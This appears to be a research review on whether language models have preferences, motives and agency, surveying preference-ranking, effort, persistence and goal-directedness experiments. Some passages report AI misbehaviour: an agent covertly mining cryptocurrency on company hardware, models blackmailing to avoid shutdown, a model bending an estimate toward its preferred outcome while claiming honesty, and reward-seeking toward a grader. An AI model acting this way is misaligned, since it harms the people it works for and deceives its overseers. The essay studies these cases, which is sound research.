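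Training can easily explain why models avoid unwelcome truths. People who grade a model's answers may give lower marks to answers they dislike, and a model can learn from this to stay away from the subject. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that training on human ratings, which once made models flatter their users, may now make them avoid saying anything unflattering. The avoidance would then be a side effect of the reward, even though developers want honest assistants.

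### Does training explain the preferences?

Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences "emergent", meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. Their examples include the aversion to tedium, the preference for leisure questions, and a dislike of tasks from real estate and retail. A developer would have no obvious reason to train a model to avoid real estate.

But a preference can come from training without being one of its objectives. The researchers had no base models to compare, so they could not tell whether the preferences came from human writing or from post-training. The label "real estate" may also stand for something else those tasks share, as the researchers acknowledge.

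An unexplained preference also would not show that the model has a motive, since training, like evolution, can leave behind tendencies that serve no purpose. Whether a preference reflects a motive depends mainly on what it does besides settle a choice between A and B.

### Consistent rankings of outcomes

Much of the interest in models' preferences comes from earlier work on stated preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They found that a utility function, which gives each outcome a single number, described the choices well, and better for more capable models. They took this as evidence that models develop value systems that their developers did not explicitly program.

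Wang and colleagues found the same trend in choices between questions. More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to choose in cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The correlation between capability and such cycles was −0.67. Some weaker models were inconsistent because they kept picking the option in the same position, whether first or second. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for professional tasks, which is too weak to rule out chance.

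A utility function that fits the choices only restates them, as with the monkey that gives up juice for a view. A model trained on a lot of text about pandas and cockroaches could consistently rank saving a panda above saving a cockroach without wanting anything for either animal. Many people who have never done anything to help pandas would give the same answer.

### Writing for a cause

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models will work for the outcomes they rank highly. The researchers asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting political policies. The rankings were very consistent, and on average correctly predicted 94% of the choices kept aside for testing.

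Each model then entered imaginary competitions in which it wrote an essay, a summary of a grant proposal or a report on a technical failure, or translated a Chinese passage. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to pay for an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome had been promised for each.

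If the models cared about the outcomes, they should have written better entries for the ones they preferred. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. Of the rest, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

Other changes to the prompt did make a difference:

| Comparison | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
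| Told to make the greatest possible effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Plain urging easily beat the ordinary prompt, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell the difference. Entries written for preferred outcomes were no better than those from the ordinary prompt, so the models had room to improve. A larger gap between the two outcomes did not reliably improve the entries, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

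The models ranked the outcomes consistently, but they did not use their ability to write well to get the ones they ranked higher. This counts against the rankings expressing goals, because an agent with a goal should put more effort into an action when the action serves that goal.

The response to urging does not show motivation either, because a model told to write a better essay may just be following an instruction. The researchers also selected writing tasks on which urging worked. Ackerman's blog post *do llms have desires* reports that a similar prompt did not improve scores on standard tests of science, maths and programming.

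It is more puzzling that the models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, such as research on biological weapons, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. So an outcome can affect how well a model writes. Post-training teaches models not to help with harmful projects, and this may have made them write worse even if they had no desire to prevent the project.

### What the writing experiment leaves open

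The models may not have believed that a sponsor would save 1,000 lives because of an essay. Ackerman replies that harmful outcomes did have an effect in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed doubt. This is fair, but a trained reluctance to help with weapons might work even when the model takes the story to be fictional.

Zhou and Ackerman did not test base models or the strongest models available, and they did not compare the models with humans. A conscientious translator might do equally good work whether the fee went to a panda reserve or a spider reserve, while still preferring one of them.

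They also studied a different kind of preference than Wang and colleagues did. Working for a prize is instrumentally motivated, whereas choosing a question because one likes answering it would be intrinsically motivated. A model might enjoy writing about memory and be indifferent to the fate of giraffes. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether models like some activities more than others.

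A single experiment could combine the two by making the activity the prize. A model would first sort a long list of words, and only if it sorted carefully would it get to answer a leisure question instead of another dull one. Rats passed a similar test when they learned a maze for the chance to explore a box. If models sorted more carefully for the chance to write about memory, that would be much better evidence of a motive than choosing the question without having to work for it.

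*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) came closer to this by letting Claude models choose letters to read by theme and sometimes paying more coins for the less attractive themes. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose their favourite theme 42% and 55% of the time when it cost them no coins, and about 25% of the time when it did. This is some evidence that the theme mattered to them, but it is hard to know what a coin is worth to a language model, whereas juice has a clear value to a thirsty monkey that gives it up for information.

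### Advice, accuracy and persistence

Preferences seem to affect what models recommend. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rank possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, the models recommended giving to the recipients they had ranked highly. Correlations between the ranking and recommendation scores ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they had ranked low.

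Asking a model which charity it prefers is close to asking which it would recommend, since someone who thinks a charity is better will usually recommend it. A harder test was whether models would do better work for recipients they preferred. When correct answers to reading questions would win money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for preferred recipients, by less than one percentage point. One was less accurate for them, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that needed tools, preferences made no detectable difference, though there were too few trials to rule out a small one.

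Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may suppress the effect of the preferences, or that the preferences may be shallow associations that never had much influence on behaviour. Only the first explanation would allow for a motive that might appear when helpfulness mattered less. Zhou and Ackerman's findings fit either explanation.

Preferences measured by asking models questions can also be a poor guide to their other behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their choices in the last round of economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models themselves would end up with.

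The best evidence on the other side is *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In one case, the good cause would get the donation if the estimate was 40 million or less. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then kept revising its assumptions, while insisting that it was being honest, until it reached 36 million.

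This looks much more like pursuing a goal, because the model changed its approach until it got the better outcome. It may have succeeded here and not in the writing competitions because altering an estimate is easier than writing a better essay. The choice was also between a good cause and a bad one, as in the comparison with harmful outcomes, and training gives models strong reasons to favour good causes.

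In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to send money with a tool that always failed, and counted how often they tried. All the models tried more times for some recipients than for others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried most often when they had chosen the recipient, even though the researchers assigned them those same recipients in other trials. GPT-5.5 did not show this pattern.

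Self-determination theory would predict more persistence after a free choice, and persistence is a better sign of motivation than a ranking. But Gemini was still trying in 68% of its free-choice runs when the researchers stopped it after about 149 attempts, so its persistence may reflect being stuck in a loop more than determination to help.

A third experiment suggests that some of these preferences are weak. When friends asked for a random choice between two outings, several models tended to pick the one they had rated higher. This tendency disappeared when the models had a tool that flipped a coin. An agent that strongly preferred one outing could have ignored the coin or flipped it again.

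### Asking models how motivated they are

In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues asked five older models to rate their motivation for many tasks from 0 to 100. The models gave high ratings to explaining code and low ones to counting to a billion, and they gave similar ratings when asked again. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks and carried one out, and they were more likely to choose the task with the higher rating. Higher ratings also went with better work, as judged by a language model, with average correlations of 0.33 to 0.41 depending on when and how the researchers asked for the ratings.

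The ratings are clearly not random, but they may not measure motivation. Ackerman points out that a model's report of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. That would explain the link with quality and could also explain the choices. Zhou and Ackerman avoided the problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

Nahum and colleagues also tried to change the models' motivation. Promising $1,000 raised the ratings and made models more likely to choose a task, but such encouragement did not reliably improve their work. Telling a model that a task was futile or meaningless did make its work worse. In people, that would suggest a loss of motivation, but the futility prompt also said there was no point in trying hard, so the model may have been following an instruction.

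### Preferences that change with the persona

None of these experiments looks inside the model. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did, using two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They first gave each task a score based on which tasks a model chose to do. They then looked for a way to predict the score from the model's internal activity after it had read the task:

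score = w · x + b

Here x is a long list of numbers recording the activity, w gives each number a weight, and b is a constant. The researchers call w the preference vector. On tasks they had not used to find it, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

They next changed Gemma's activity as it read a pair of tasks, adding the vector at the words of the first task and subtracting it at the words of the second. This raised the chance that Gemma would choose the first task to about 99%. Reversing the change lowered it to about 1%, and a random vector had no effect. So the vector can cause Gemma's choices as well as match them.

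This is the most direct evidence of a mechanism behind a language model's preferences, beyond a utility inferred from its choices. The mechanism is not a reward, because a deployed model learns nothing from it, so it would not be a desire under Schroeder's theory. The method did not control Qwen's choices in the same way, so the mechanism may differ between models.

How a task scored on the vector depended on the persona. With Gemma's usual assistant persona, harmless requests scored 4.5 points higher than harmful ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, harmful requests scored 1.2 points higher. The same vector could steer the choices of every persona the researchers tried, so the personas seem to share some of the mechanism for evaluating tasks, even though they favour different ones.

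Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that stayed the same under every persona and found no clear sign of any. This counts against a single hidden agent with its own motives behind all the personas, but individual personas could still have motives of their own. The researchers suggest that personas are better candidates than models for having interests that matter morally.

Slama and colleagues cite some evidence that values can resist a change of character. In work by Bruce Lee and others, models' value judgements stayed stable under a variety of persona prompts. An evil persona may be a more drastic change than most. Wang and colleagues did not vary the persona, so we do not know whether a model given the persona of a contented filing clerk would still choose the shorter list.

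## Tests for agency in AI systems

An AI system that began to explore or play without outside reward might seem to be approaching general intelligence. People appear to value rewards they generate themselves at least as much as food or money, whereas engineers usually train AI systems on rewards chosen for them. On this reasoning, a system that came to prefer its own rewards would be more like a person.

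Even simple agents can have intrinsic motivation. Schmidhuber's first curiosity reward can be written in one line, and the agent that played *Super Mario Bros.* without a score was far from generally intelligent. Great ability doesn't seem to require such motives either, since the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem showed no evidence of having any. Unrewarded behaviour is therefore a poor sign of general intelligence, but it might still be a sign of agency.

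Behaviour that we can't explain may be noise, imitation or a fault rather than a sign of agency. The agent that kept crossing between two rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* was stuck on a random feature of the game, though it might have looked fascinated by the doorway. Explaining behaviour doesn't rule out agency either. Scientists understand hunger fairly well, and a hungry person looking for lunch is still an agent. So finding the line of code or the stage of training that made a system curious would not show that it lacks agency.

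### What makes something an agent?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can treat something as an agent when this helps us predict it. He called this the intentional stance, which means assuming that the thing has beliefs and desires and acts on them rationally. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. Physics predicts a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does, because the desire doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it keeps the room warm" and "it switches on below 19 degrees" are about equally simple. For the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than the huge list of numbers that makes up the network that chose its moves.

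On Dennett's view, agency depends partly on the observer. Someone who could predict a person atom by atom would have no need to mention desires. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin looks instead at a system's history. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that agents learn to respond to features of their surroundings, as a bird learns to peck at red pellets. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that labels pictures, also meets this condition, because it learns to answer "panda" when shown a panda, but it doesn't seem to have a goal.

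Butlin thinks the image classifier AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it never learns to do one thing for the sake of another. A program that learns to play Atari games by reinforcement has to choose moves that score nothing now but make points available later. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) concludes that reinforcement learners are agents in a minimal sense, and that those which use a model of the world to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

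By this standard, a base model is more like AlexNet, because it learns to predict text that its own guesses did not affect. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, where opening the right file may be rewarded only twenty steps later, should make the model a minimal agent. But a minimal agent need only be able to use means to an end, and that end may be as trivial as a game score.

*Goals Without Authors*, a 2026 essay by the non-profit AI safety group LawZero, uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that designers did not specify. LawZero thinks that models begin to acquire it by imitating people who have goals, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens it. In one of its examples, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an AI agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and was using the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. In another,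 models in a simulated company resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown.

These cases are good evidence that models can do harmful things nobody asked for, but weaker evidence of motives pursued for their own sake. The agent at Alibaba may have wanted money or computing power for some further purpose. A model trained on many stories about machines fighting for survival may blackmail someone because that is what happens in such stories. LawZero reports that Claude stopped blackmailing when told to put ethical principles first, which we would not expect if it had a strong drive to survive.

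Other definitions would classify some systems differently. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* defines it as pursuing goals autonomously over long periods. A chess program that searches ahead seems to meet only the first definition, while a worm that follows a chemical trail may meet only the second.

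### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They watched a triangle move around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two kinds of explanation. In the first, the triangle is a device that follows a table of rules, such as "if you were going up and there is a wall ahead, turn left". In the second, it is an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes the shortest route. Each kind of explanation gives the observed path some probability, averaged over all the possible tables or all the possible goals. If the two kinds were equally likely to begin with, then

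P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device, which made the triangle 99.9% likely to be an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable for a device as for an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it moved randomly, its path fitted both explanations badly, but it was 92% likely to be a device.

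A child who runs in circles for fun would presumably count as a device too, because running in circles is not one of the four goals. The researchers could add it to the list, but if they added a goal for every pattern they saw, everything would count as an agent, even a stone, which maximises a reward for lying still.

### Would it act differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

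Their example is a mouse on an icy path, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Its chances of getting the cheese are

- if it goes right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- if it goes left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

An observer who sees the mouse go right every day can't tell whether it wants cheese or just always turns right. To find out, the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. Allowing for slips on the ice, going left now gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting the cheese. Alternatively, the experimenter could leave the cheese where it was and make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, which also makes left the better choice. A mouse that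 wants cheese should switch in both cases, and one with a habit of turning right should not.

Whether a system passes this test depends on where we draw its boundary. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but that the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer changes. Butlin disagrees about the trained policy, arguing that the history that gave it a goal does not disappear when learning stops.

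A deployed language model complicates this disagreement. Its weights are fixed, but it can read that two buttons have swapped functions and press the other one. It can therefore pass the causal test for changes it learns about during a conversation. If it fails, we need to check whether it understood the change before concluding that it has no goal.

### How strongly does it pursue a goal?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it has a certain goal. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The researchers consider mice with every possible rate of success, from those that always avoid the cheese, through those that move at random, to those that always reach it. They pick the rate that best predicts what this mouse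 does. They then compare those predictions with random guessing:

goal-directedness = average of [ln P(action | goal) − ln P(action | chance)]

For this mouse, the first part averages 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The second is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the measure shows only how unlikely the mouse's success or failure is to be an accident.

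A measure of goal-directedness depends on which goal is tested. If the goal can be to perform exactly the actions that the system performed, any system with fixed habits gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest looking at effects on the world instead, and warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. But a measure that leaves out the actions themselves could miss motives pursued for their own sake, since someone who dances for the pleasure of dancing may have no goal beyond the movements. Curiosity is easier to measure, because the goal can be a change in the information the system has, such as what it has written in its notes.

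The measure also can't always separate an end from a means. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent's actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent will score as at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. A mouse that collects cheese only to feed its young will seem at least as interested in cheese as in feeding them. To find out which it wants for its own sake, an experimenter has to break the connection, for example by removing the young and seeing whether the mouse still collects cheese.

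Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. If the grid contains no cheese, MacDermott's measure gives a score of 0 both to a mouse that desperately wants some and to one that wanders at random, because neither can affect whether it gets cheese. By the same standard, Newton's decades of alchemy would not count as evidence that he wanted to make gold. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that "wanting cheese" is vague. The mouse might want this piece or any piece, or want it now or tomorrow, or just want to stop being hungry.

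An experimenter can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse first. Nobody can test them all, so we can know a goal only as precisely as experiments have distinguished it from others. It seems reasonable to keep measuring while being modest about the results.

### Measurements on language models

A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They first tested each model on the parts of a task, then calculated how well it should do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully:

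goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong. Suppose that random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, that the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm, and that it actually reaches 16 cm. Its score is then 0.5.

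Most of the models, which are now old, scored below 1 on some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before continuing. The models ranked in a fairly similar order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task.

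Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goals they were given, but a shortfall could be a clue to other goals. For example, training may have rewarded short answers or quick work, so a model that measures each block only once could be pursuing speed at the expense of height. Carelessness could also produce the same score.

Looking inside a model can help to distinguish a lack of motivation from a mistake. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way to a goal square through grids with walls. They found that its internal activity contained a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and that its moves broadly fitted that map. If the map is inaccurate, a wrong turn may be a sensible step towards where the map places the goal.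 The model's performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grid, so it had not just learned to favour one direction.

These experiments all gave the model its goal, so they show how to measure goal pursuit but not whether a model has goals of its own.

### Tests borrowed from animal psychology

Psychologists have a standard test for whether a rat presses a lever to get food or out of habit. They train the rat to press, then put it off the food by pairing the food with an injection that makes the rat ill. Later they check whether it still presses the lever. Researchers call behaviour goal-directed if it changes when the animal no longer wants the outcome, or when the action no longer produces it (*Navigation through the complex world*, 2023). In experiments that began with work by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in 1981, rats with moderate training pressed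 less, while rats with a lot of training often kept pressing (*Predictive representations*, 2024).

To adapt this to AI, suppose that a language model with free time keeps experimenting on a simulated pendulum. The simulation has unusual physics, so the model can't look up how the pendulum behaves. It may want to find out, or it may be imitating the curious scientists it has read about. The two explanations tend to predict different results:

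| Change | If it wants to find out | If it is imitating a curious character |
|---|---|---|
| Make the outcome worthless by telling it the answer | Drops the question and looks for one it can't answer | Often carries on experimenting |
| Charge a price for each experiment | Pays at first, but runs fewer experiments as the price rises | Pays or refuses with little regard to the price |
| Block the usual route by disabling the pendulum's controls | Looks for another way to get the answer | Repeats the usual steps, or writes as if they had worked |
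| Change the prompt or persona | Still investigates when it gets the chance | Behaves like the new character |
| Test the base model | May show little interest, if the motive came from post-training | Shows similar interest after a suitable opening text |

Making the outcome worthless takes some care when a model may pursue the activity for its own sake. If the experimenter only ensures that nobody will read the results, a model that wants to know the answer should keep experimenting, but so should one that experiments out of habit. Telling the model the answer separates the two better, because it removes only what the curious model wants. The habitual model should still carry on, as should one that simply likes swinging pendulums, although the latter might stop taking measurements.

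Arghal and colleagues ran something close to this test. In one set of grids, their model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. This looks more like a habit than a goal, and the habit may come from stories and games in which keys matter. But the prompt described what keys do, so the model may have treated the key as part of its task.

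A price tests how much a model wants something only if the model has a reason to care about what it gives up. It is doubtful that the models in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* had such a reason to care about their coins. Each model had 200 coins, enough for ten visits to the room with letters on its favourite themes. A model that chose a cheaper room may have wanted to read more letters, or it may have absorbed the idea that saving money is sensible. A clearer test would make the model give up something it needs for the activity itself. For example, the experimenter could give it 100 actions in total and vary how many each swing of the pendulum uses.

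Effort is another thing a model might give up for a goal, and researchers can measure some of it without asking a judge. When Zhou and Ackerman urged models to try hard, the models' reports on technical failures grew by about 66 words on average and used rarer words. Offering a prize that the models ranked highly did not reliably change any of the features the researchers measured. Counting how many times a model measures a block is a similar test, because each extra measurement adds less than the one before. But Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, so a high count may reflect a fault rather than effort.

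Everitt and colleagues also tested how models respond to a setback. They asked each model to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell when it reached a certain height, and recorded whether the model rebuilt it. Apart from the Gemini models, those that had scored as more goal-directed also tended to rebuild more. This measures persistence, but the models could rebuild the tower the same way as before. A harder test is to block a model's route to its goal so that it has to find another, as one of the agents on the MIT island did to get inside its ring.

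Tests that change the prompt should also include changes that shouldn't matter. Everitt and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash built somewhat better towers when told to "really go for it", and worse ones when told the answer didn't matter. A person with a real interest in towers might respond the same way, so some sensitivity to encouragement is compatible with a motive. Sensitivity to trivial changes is more worrying. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* gave models a questionnaire about their wellbeing, sometimes with an irrelevant addition to the prompt, such as an instruction to put a flower emoji after every word or to dislike cats. The models' answers generally changed, which makes it harder to treat them as reports of anything stable.

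A very good imitator could pass the first three tests. If it is playing a scientist, it can stop when it learns the answer, refuse to give up too much for it, and find a way around a broken control, because a scientist would. Changing the persona would show whether the curiosity belongs to the character or to the model as a whole. It would not show that the character's curiosity is fake, since a character that reliably adapts its behaviour to find things out meets most definitions of agency.

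If the base model also experiments on the pendulum, the assistant's interest may have started as imitation, but post-training could still have turned it into a goal. Researchers could check this by saving copies of a model at several stages of training and running the other tests on each. Rats tend to become less sensitive to the value of an outcome with more training. The versions of o3 that researchers tested for reward-seeking changed in the opposite direction, with the later one responding more to what it had learned about the grader. If later copies of a model also became quicker to drop a question once they knew the answer, and better at finding new ways to investigate, that would be good evidence that training had turned imitation into a goal.
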